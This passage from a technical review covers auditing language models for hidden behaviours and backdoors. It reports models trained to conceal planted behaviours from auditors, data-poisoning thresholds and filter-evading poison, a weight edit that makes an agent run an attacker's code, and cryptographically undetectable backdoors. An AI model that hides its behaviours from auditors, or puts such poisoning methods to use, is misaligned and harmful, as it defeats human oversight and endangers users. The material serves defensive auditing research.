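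Before the concealment training, an auditor could learn the cause by asking the model. When asked in one conversation why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds, the model attributed this to errors in reward models and mentioned the Oxford study. After the training, it answered the same question by saying that this was just a helpful way to express probabilities.

The researchers then tried two indirect methods. One made the model write the user's next message, in the hope that it would reveal something it had learned to withhold as an assistant. The other had it complete a third-person description of an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes, stopping just before the reason. Both had worked before the concealment training. Afterwards, the model almost never mentioned reward models in 100 attempts with each method. An auditor limited to these queries would still see the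 odd habits, but not their explanation.

A sparse autoencoder looked more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard one, trained without the planted documents, and found a feature that activated when the model quoted unnecessary population figures, recommended films or urged people to vote. It also activated on documents about the Oxford study, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to its training documents about reward models.

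However, the researchers had used the training data to find and interpret the feature. They ranked features by their activity on prompts from the preference training, then checked the chosen feature against the planted documents. An auditor could probably replace the prompts, which came from a public collection, but not the documents. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor without the documents might easily have taken it for a general sign of technical content. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a real audit, so they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped in one.

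### AuditBench: 56 models and no data search

A single test model can make a tool look better or worse than it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are conspicuous, such as constant flattery, while others are subtle or conditional, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or praise reserved for people who work at Anthropic.

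For each behaviour, the researchers made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it with either 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behaviour or 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To hide it, they trained the model either to copy evasive answers or to prefer evasive answers to confessions. Before this training, document-trained models confessed about 51% of the time and demonstration-trained ones about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' post about the benchmark. Training the models to prefer evasive answers worked better than training them to copy such answers, and reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

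The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model it was auditing. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, the agent named up to ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. None of the tool sets included a search of the training data, so the benchmark measures what an auditor can achieve with only queries and weights.

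Three of the tools change how the agent questions the model. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message. In text completion, the model continues plain text without any chat format. The researchers also made assisted versions, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The table gives the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report across all 56 models.

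| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only queries to the model, though an auditor would need a service that allows raw text completion or lets the user write part of the reply. Tools that used the weights helped mainly on the easiest models. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

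The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs with document-trained models, probably because those models had learned to write documents about themselves. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger concealment, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Poisoned examples normally demonstrate a behaviour instead of describing it, so the demonstration-trained models are closer to typical backdoored models.

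The hidden behaviour most like a backdoor was praise for Anthropic's staff, because it is triggered by a user's claim to work there. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no tool that used the weights helped. In assisted user sampling, the model had to write the user's part, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated them with how it treated everyone else. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, where both models had the weaker concealment. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar leak of training data, but the messages leaked here showed a topic trigger, so there was no fixed phrase to extract.

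### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the audit. The agent never used unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent time investigating them. Agents that read the results from Petri asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. The agents with Petri's results missed behaviours that agents with only chat would normally have found.

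Correct evidence did not always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by showing features about competitive programming, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, the agents in the 2026 audit could search the planted documents in the training data but looked elsewhere. How much data access helps therefore depends on whether the auditor knows how to search the data. Anthropic's experiments may understate the value of the data for a skilled person, or overstate it where the planted text was easy to recognise.

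AuditBench also provides no false positive rate, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. An agent that names ten suspects in every model can therefore score well. Llama has oddities that the researchers did not remove, and on a clean model the agent might report some of these as hidden behaviours.

Anthropic did include clean models in a separate blind test. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage work inside the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. Two clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. It could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The test was also limited because the models trained to sabotage did not try to hide it.

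### How much a reference model can replace

An auditor without the training data may still have the public model that the suspect model was derived from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two ways of using such a reference model to audit the AuditBench models.

The first way works on the weights. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the original from the fine-tuned version and writes the difference as a sum of simple parts:

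W_suspect − W_original = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and pushes the layer's output in one direction u, with a strength s. The method keeps only the strongest part. The idea is that a planted behaviour is concentrated there, while the weaker parts contain the many small side effects of fine-tuning. AuditBench was a favourable case because the training that planted each behaviour could add at most 64 such parts to a matrix.

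The second method, adversarial decoding, compares the two models' predictions for each next token and exaggerates the differences. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5% in the suspect model and 0.01% in the reference model. It would almost never appear in an ordinary answer, but because it is 50 times as likely in the suspect, the method makes it more likely to appear. The study calls this a black-box method, although it requires the model's scores for possible next tokens, not just its text.

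Comparing weights worked substantially better than earlier methods on the document-trained models, but stayed close to the baseline on the demonstration-trained ones. Adversarial decoding performed as well, and it also worked without the original model by using a reference model with a safety prompt instead. A reference model can therefore replace some of what the training data would reveal, but comparing weights helped mainly on the kind of model that assisted text completion could already audit well.

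The training data would probably help a great deal in auditing the demonstration-trained models. Half of the 6,000 conversations used to plant each behaviour demonstrate it, so an auditor who read ten at random would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one demonstration. That might be enough to identify constant flattery or invented citations. A slight preference for Russia's interests would take more reading, because the auditor would have to notice that separate answers, each fairly reasonable, lean the same way.

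## Rare or harmless-looking poison in large training sets

Reading a handful of training examples is enough to find a backdoor when half of them demonstrate the planted behaviour. An attacker would rather plant very few such examples, or make them look like the rest of the data. Hughes and colleagues call it "easy" to check training data for backdoors, but they expect attackers to hide the evidence and conclude that auditors should not count on having the data.

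The word count on about 1,100 fine-tuning examples supports the claim that checking is easy, but only for a small dataset with a one-word trigger. Whether the poisoned examples are still there to find depends on the attacker. A dishonest employee or supplier may be able to delete them from the developer's copy of the data. Someone who plants text on public websites can't, because taking a page down does not remove it from a dataset that already contains it, so they have to rely on the poison being rare or looking harmless.

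Researchers also disagree about whether auditors can expect to have the data, largely because they have different auditors in mind. Hughes and colleagues describe an outsider checking a downloaded model for a secret loyalty, and an employee of a leading AI company checking whether a model would undermine the company's controls. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, developed a detection method that needs the prompts from the suspect dataset, and they consider this realistic for a lab auditing its own training data. Hughes and colleagues are probably right that the outsider can't expect to have the data, but they seem too pessimistic about a developer worried about poison from the web, who still has every document.

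### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few poisoned documents a web attacker might need. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

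The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the successful backdoors caused rises of more than 200.

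In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

However, producing gibberish is a very simple target behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

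### Poison that outlasts later training

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted behaviours survive later training, using much more poison. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. The last column gives the researchers' view of which filters might catch the poison, though they did not test any filters.

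| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Survived later training | Filters that might catch the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of prompts | Filters for unpredictable text |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Yes | Probably few |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No | Filters for toxic text |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Yes | Probably few |

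The harmful-request backdoor failed, whereas the backdoors planted by fine-tuning in the sleeper agents experiments survived safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, since they were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full training run. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

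The lowest poisoning rate at which Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor clearly survived later training was 0.001% of tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0004% of a 100-billion-token training set. That is below Zhang and colleagues' rate, so 250 documents may not be enough for a backdoor to survive later training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) also suggests that 250 is a low estimate for more complicated behaviour. Its backdoors made AI agents run a harmful command. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoors survived later training on clean data and became stronger as models grew, up to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker of two trigger types, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on just 1.4% of prompts.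 That result comes from a single training run.

Poison also has to get through the cleaning that developers routinely apply to web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would reach a training set. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages and posted nothing online. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is

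0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. The filters hardly distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones, 7.2% of which passed. Rewriting the text with a language model, another common step, preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims but removed gibberish poison, so ordinary data processing can fairly easily destroy the backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

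### Screening without a lead

Now suppose the poison does get through, and an auditor has the data but no idea what to look for. This is screening. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the training set of Souly and colleagues' largest model has 260 million documents. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned, is

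250 / (250 + 0.001 × 260,000,000) ≈ 0.1%.

The auditor gets about 260,000 false alarms. Reading them at one a minute would take one person more than two years of full-time work. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

A lead changes this calculation greatly. The table uses the same 250 poisoned documents and applies if the search finds all of them. The rates for clean documents are invented.

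| What the auditor knows | Clean documents that match | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 1 in 1,000 | 260,000 | 0.1% |
| The target behaviour | 1 in 10,000 | 26,000 | 1% |
| The trigger, a rare phrase | 1 in 1,000,000 | 260 | 49% |
| The trigger, a string found nowhere else | None | 0 | 100% |

An auditor who knows only the behaviour can do better than the second row suggests by comparing the matching documents. If the behaviour is gibberish, the 26,250 matches would include many corrupted files, but 250 of them would contain the same trigger. A string that normally occurs in one document in a million would probably appear in none of them. The auditor could therefore count how often unusual strings repeat across the matches and read only the documents that share one. This works for a fixed trigger, but much less well when the trigger is a topic or a style.

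False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants a clean model. As with spectral signatures for images, the developer can discard everything the filter flags, and losing 0.1% of a huge dataset does almost no harm. The bigger problem is poison that the filter misses. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of it, because a small amount is enough to plant a backdoor. A filter that catches 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expects this filter can plant 2,500 and still get 250 through. If a filter catches a share r, the attacker needs about 250/(1 − r) documents, or 25,000 when r is 99%. A good filter therefore forces the attacker to plant more documents, which leaves more evidence for an auditor to find.

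### Tracing a known symptom

Tracing starts from a model's behavior and looks for the training examples that caused it. The investigator agents that found planted documents by semantic search were tracing, because they already knew of odd behaviors to search for. To trace a backdoor, someone usually has to see a triggered output first, perhaps in the logs of a deployed model.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that traces the answers of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool looks for word-for-word matches:

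1. Before anyone uses the tool, it sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows, much like the entries in a dictionary.
2. For each position in an answer, it looks up the longest passage that also occurs in the data.
3. It keeps the passages that are least likely to occur by chance and retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the prompt and the answer.

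Because the data is sorted, the tool can trace a typical answer through one model's 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds. When a language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

This kind of tracing should work well if a backdoor produces a fixed harmful command, because the command would appear word for word in the poisoned documents. It would probably fail on the gibberish backdoor, which produces different random text each time, so the auditor would have to search for parts of the prompt instead. Small changes to the text also make its source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On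 passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another method, because every new name interrupted a match.

Influence estimates address the question of cause more directly. They approximate what would happen to an answer x if the developer removed a training example z and retrained the model. A standard estimate is proportional to

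∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the model's loss on a text, and the gradients ∇L measure how that loss responds to small changes in the parameters. H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model. A large positive value means z probably made x more likely, even if the two texts share no words. But the method needs a gradient for every training example and some way to handle H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

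*TRAK* (2023) describes a test of such methods on a smaller problem. Researchers fine-tune a language model on abstracts and pick facts that it gets right only after fine-tuning. The method then has to find the abstracts that state those facts. Poison may be harder to trace than a fact stated in one or two places. If 500 documents teach a backdoor and 250 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero. Khaddaj and colleagues encountered this problem with images when half the poison was enough to teach a backdoor fully.

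### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Screening and tracing both rely on the assumption that a poisoned example contains something recognisable. In 2025, researchers described an effect called subliminal learning that challenges this assumption. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining answers may then name the cat as its favourite animal, even though the dataset never mentions cats.

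The effect is fragile, at least in the public models that Nief and colleagues studied. They trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. Preferences for particular animals transferred best at a middling rank, which differed between animals, and did not transfer when they trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at all, and the effect did not appear in Llama 3.1.

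It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, a student model from the Qwen family was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals under the same prompt, but in only 1% under its usual prompt. The name in the prompt acted much like a trigger, although no one had designed it as one and it was not visible in the numbers.

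Ordinary sentences can carry a trait too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher, which had a favourite animal, paraphrased sentences on other subjects. Training the student on these paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even through sentences that contradicted it. For example, when a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased hostile remarks about them, a student trained on the paraphrases also came to prefer dolphins.

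### Filters that fail even when told about the attack

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to be closely related, which makes it less useful to an attacker. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. The researchers had a teacher with a hidden preference for a subject, such as the United Kingdom, write concise answers to everyday requests, then removed the answers that revealed the preference. Students from other model families still picked it up, including GPT-4.1 when trained on data written by Google's Gemma 3.

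Draganov also worked on ToxScreen, so overlapping groups made the claim that checking data is "easy" and produced some of the best evidence against it.

The study tested two filters, with and without inside knowledge of the attack. One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other was a language model acting as a judge. In one version, the judge received a full description of the attack and its target. On the poisoned datasets written by Gemma 3, no version of either filter flagged more than 6% of the examples. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so flagging rates this low are not evidence of poison. Both filters did, however, catch every poisoned example in a dataset with an ordinary inserted trigger.

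The next table shows how well the attack worked on GPT-4.1 mini after each defence, measured by how often the model named the hidden subject when asked for its favourite example of that kind, such as its favourite country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10%, as a control | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
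| Word frequencies, with clean data of the same kind | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE (lowest to highest) | 56–72% | 64–82% | 49–65% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the same kinds of poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing cut the preference for Reagan from 78% to 24% and roughly halved two others. It did not reduce the preference for the United Kingdom. Where paraphrasing worked, it may have replaced some of the wording that carried the preference.

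The attack can also plant a backdoor. One version poisoned half of a 50,000-example dataset so that mentioning Ronald Reagan made the model more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion. This version also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. The trigger was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also had some effect.

Asking the trained model simple questions sometimes worked better than examining the data. A judge suspected a problem in every test of models with the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well on the backdoored models, whose preference mostly stayed hidden until the trigger appeared.

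Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the dataset to be poisoned. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A few hundred such examples scattered across a web-sized corpus would therefore probably do nothing. The realistic danger is that a company fine-tunes its model on a dataset written largely by someone else's model. In that case, knowing who produced the dataset may be more useful than reading it.

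### Looking at the dataset as a whole

A preference too faint to see in one answer may still show up in the average of thousands. Jürß and Liò turned this idea into a test for Phantom Transfer datasets. They convert each answer a into a list of numbers φ(a) that represents its meaning, do the same for a clean model's answer to the same prompt q, and calculate

Φ = average over the dataset of [φ(a) − φ(clean answer to q)].

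They then look for the 20 words or names closest in meaning to Φ. For one dataset with a hidden bias toward the United Kingdom, a version of the test returned "telly", "bloke" and "chap".

With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, the best version of the test matched the hidden subject 97% of the time and a wrong subject 7%. When the auditor did not know which model had written the data and used two others for comparison, these rates were 57% and 11%. The second setup is more realistic, and the test still did much better than the filters that judged examples separately. An auditor would also need to know how often the test flags clean datasets, which the 11% does not measure. The test often identifies only a general area, such as religion, and cannot distinguish praise from criticism.

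Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets with one hidden subject. Clean data would dilute the poison and quickly weaken the signal, although it would also weaken the attack. As a rough calculation, suppose poison shifts each answer by 0.05 standard deviations in some direction, which is too little to notice in a single answer. If a share p of n answers is poisoned, the average shifts by about 0.05 × p × √n standard errors. For 52,000 answers, that is 11.4 standard errors if all are poisoned, 1.1 if 10% are, and 0.1 if 1% are.

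*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither leading language models nor human annotators reliably recognise data of this kind. It proposes a method that uses both the data and access to the model's weights. Before the model is trained on the data, the method averages the model's internal activity over the dataset, then adds this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. Any change in the answers gives an early indication of what training on the data might do.

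### Retraining and defensive poisoning

For an auditor who can train models, the most direct alternative to reading the data is to retrain without a suspect source and see whether the backdoor disappears. If the trigger is known and only one of 16 sources is poisoned, the auditor can halve the list of suspects with each run and identify the source in four runs. This is practical for fine-tuning, but pretraining a large model even once is extremely expensive. The method can also fail if several sources each contain enough poison to teach the backdoor.

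Retraining can also help when the trigger is unknown. A developer who trusts part of the data can train a model on that part alone and use it as the clean reference model that many detection methods require. An auditor who has only the suspect model's weights can use those methods only if a suitable, related clean model already exists.

Defensive poisoning tries to remove a backdoor without finding it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, add four harmless backdoors of their own to the fine-tuning data, each in 1% of the examples. The idea is that the model will represent the attacker's backdoor and the defender's in a similar way, so that removing the known ones also removes the unknown one. The second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check, and minimises

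CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d)).

CE is the ordinary training loss on a prompt x with a good answer y. The prompt x_d is x with a defensive trigger, y_d is the planted reply, and π is the probability the model gives an answer. The function σ rises smoothly as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the planted one, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

Kim and Lee tested the method on models that replied rudely after one of four triggers, including a sentence structure and a writing style. In Llama-2-7B, attack success fell from 84–96% to below 1%. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without defensive poisoning left three of the four backdoors working at least 80% of the time. In Qwen3-8B, the defence lowered the share of good answers to ordinary requests from 78–85% to 77–81%, compared with 90% for a model that had never been poisoned.

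Huang and colleagues had some success with a similar method on finished agents, without the original data. Kim and Lee's version adds the defensive backdoors during the original fine-tuning, so the defender has to control that training. The attacker had also poisoned 20% of the data, or about 10,000 examples, so the results may not apply to a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining set. Even when the defence works, an auditor can't learn from it whether anyone attacked the model.

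Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant several harmless backdoors in a large pretraining run at different poisoning rates and check which ones survive to the end. This would measure how vulnerable a real model is and give auditors known backdoors on which to test their detectors.

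## Backdoors that the training data cannot reveal

An attacker who edits the weights of a finished model leaves no poisoned examples in the training data. Lazarus, a method Microsoft published in November 2026, makes a small edit of this kind without retraining. In one example Pogorelec describes, a change of date makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's code during a routine task. The developer's dataset is the same as a clean model's, so an auditor could read all of it and learn nothing about the edit.

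The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### Comparing the weights with the original

The best way to detect such an edit is to compare the model with the original. If a supplier claims to distribute a public model unchanged, its weights should match the published ones exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. If the supplier has fine-tuned the model, the auditor has to look at the pattern of differences, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanting neurons tends to make large changes in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

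This comparison, like any comparison with a reference model, misses a backdoor that both versions share. If the attacker edited the model before its first release, the developer would need an earlier internal copy that the attacker could not access.

Detection is less reliable without the original model for comparison. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, report that a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of edited models without a reference model, at a false positive rate of 9.7%. If one model in a thousand were edited, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for every edited model it found. Its results are good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to accuse a supplier. The figures apply only to edits made with this technique.

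### What "undetectable" means

The Lazarus edits leave a pattern in the weights that a detector can learn to recognise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied whether an attacker could avoid leaving any pattern that a practical test can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, but the company may have kept a secret way to get any application approved, such as changing the last few digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

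In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any given input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. Making the right change requires the key, unlike typing a trigger word, which anyone could do by accident.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. If h is the honest classifier, h̃ is the backdoored one and A is any efficient test, then

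|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| must be negligible.

The test outputs 1 when it flags a classifier, so the first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate. A test that flags 5% of clean models would also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, and its AUC would be about 0.5.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are technical terms that depend on a security parameter n, which the attacker can increase to make the backdoor harder to find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. The definition therefore allows for a test that works but would take too long to run.

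Goldwasser and colleagues define two main versions of undetectability. In the black-box version, the test can only query the model. In the white-box version, it receives a complete description of the model, including all the weights.

### A backdoor that opens only for a valid signature

The first result is that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

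The backdoored classifier treats every input as a possible signed message. Let w be the main part of the input, y a single bit and σ a block of bits that could hold a signature. The classifier computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get a chosen answer, the attacker sets y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the input. For a signature of n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

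A simpler version with a secret checksum shows why ordinary testing fails. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and secretly decides whether each group should have an odd or an even count of non-negative numbers. The backdoor activates only if every group matches. For n = 100, a given input has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of matching a randomly chosen pattern, but the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most 100 numbers.

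The checksum backdoor is easy to steal because the network contains the secret pattern, whereas with signatures it contains only the public key. Even an auditor who reads every weight cannot find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, so trigger inversion fails. The auditor could still notice from the weights that part of the network checks signatures, and so may learn that the backdoor exists, but not how to trigger it.

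The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), which is a very mild assumption in cryptography. The attacker also doesn't need the training data, because they can add the signature check to any trained classifier.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The second result is stronger but applies to a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features is a training method for a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by computing

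h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, while the random vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ stay fixed. An honest trainer draws each number in gᵢ from a normal distribution.

A malicious trainer chooses a secret vector k as the key, then draws the gᵢ from a different distribution that looks normal but makes every product gᵢ · k extremely close to a half-integer, such as 1.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input therefore moves each cosine forward by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses its sign.

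In an invented example, a loan classifier has two features with the weights −2 and −1, and a positive total means approval.

| | First cosine | Second cosine | Weighted total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 | cos(2π × 0.3) = −0.31 | −1.31 | Refuse |
| Application plus key | cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81 | cos(2π × 1.8) = 0.31 | 1.31 | Approve |

The key reverses both features, so it also reverses the total. This works for any application and any weights, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training of the weights. The key can also be small. For an input of d numbers, it changes at most d^(1/c) of them, for any constant c the attacker chooses. With 10,000 numbers and c = 2, that is at most 100.

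An auditor who knew k could expose the backdoor by computing a few of the products. Without k, telling the doctored vectors from normal ones is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. The proof assumes that even a quantum computer cannot solve these problems efficiently, an assumption that also underlies much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

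### Why the data do not help

Goldwasser and colleagues state in their abstract that this backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor with "a complete description of the network and the training data". The formal theorem mentions only the model's description, but the argument behind it also applies to the training data.

Suppose a test could use the training data to identify these backdoors. Someone with vectors of unknown origin could then honestly train a model on top of them and run the test on the model and dataset. The result would show whether the vectors were normal or doctored, but the proof rests on the assumption that nobody can determine this efficiently. The training data don't help because the attacker draws the vectors without looking at the data, then runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed examples.

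A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It rests on a different assumption, that a hidden sparse pattern is hard to find. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this result also holds when the auditor has both the parameters and the training data.

Even if the company also disclosed all the random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ, the bank would have no efficient way to tell whether they came from the honest distribution. The bank needs evidence of how the company drew the numbers, and neither the dataset nor the finished model contains it.

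The backdoor has a practical weakness because the attacker adds the same key, k, to every input. Anyone who obtains an application both before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover k. The bank could then prove that the backdoor exists, but only after catching someone using it. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, because a signature for one application is useless for another.

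Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would not produce a fully undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods exist for finding poisoned images. Adaptive attacks have since defeated those methods, but finding ordinary poisoned data does not require breaking a cryptographic assumption.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the supplier obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might do this for an honest reason, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

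The construction needs a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The honest supplier turns the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

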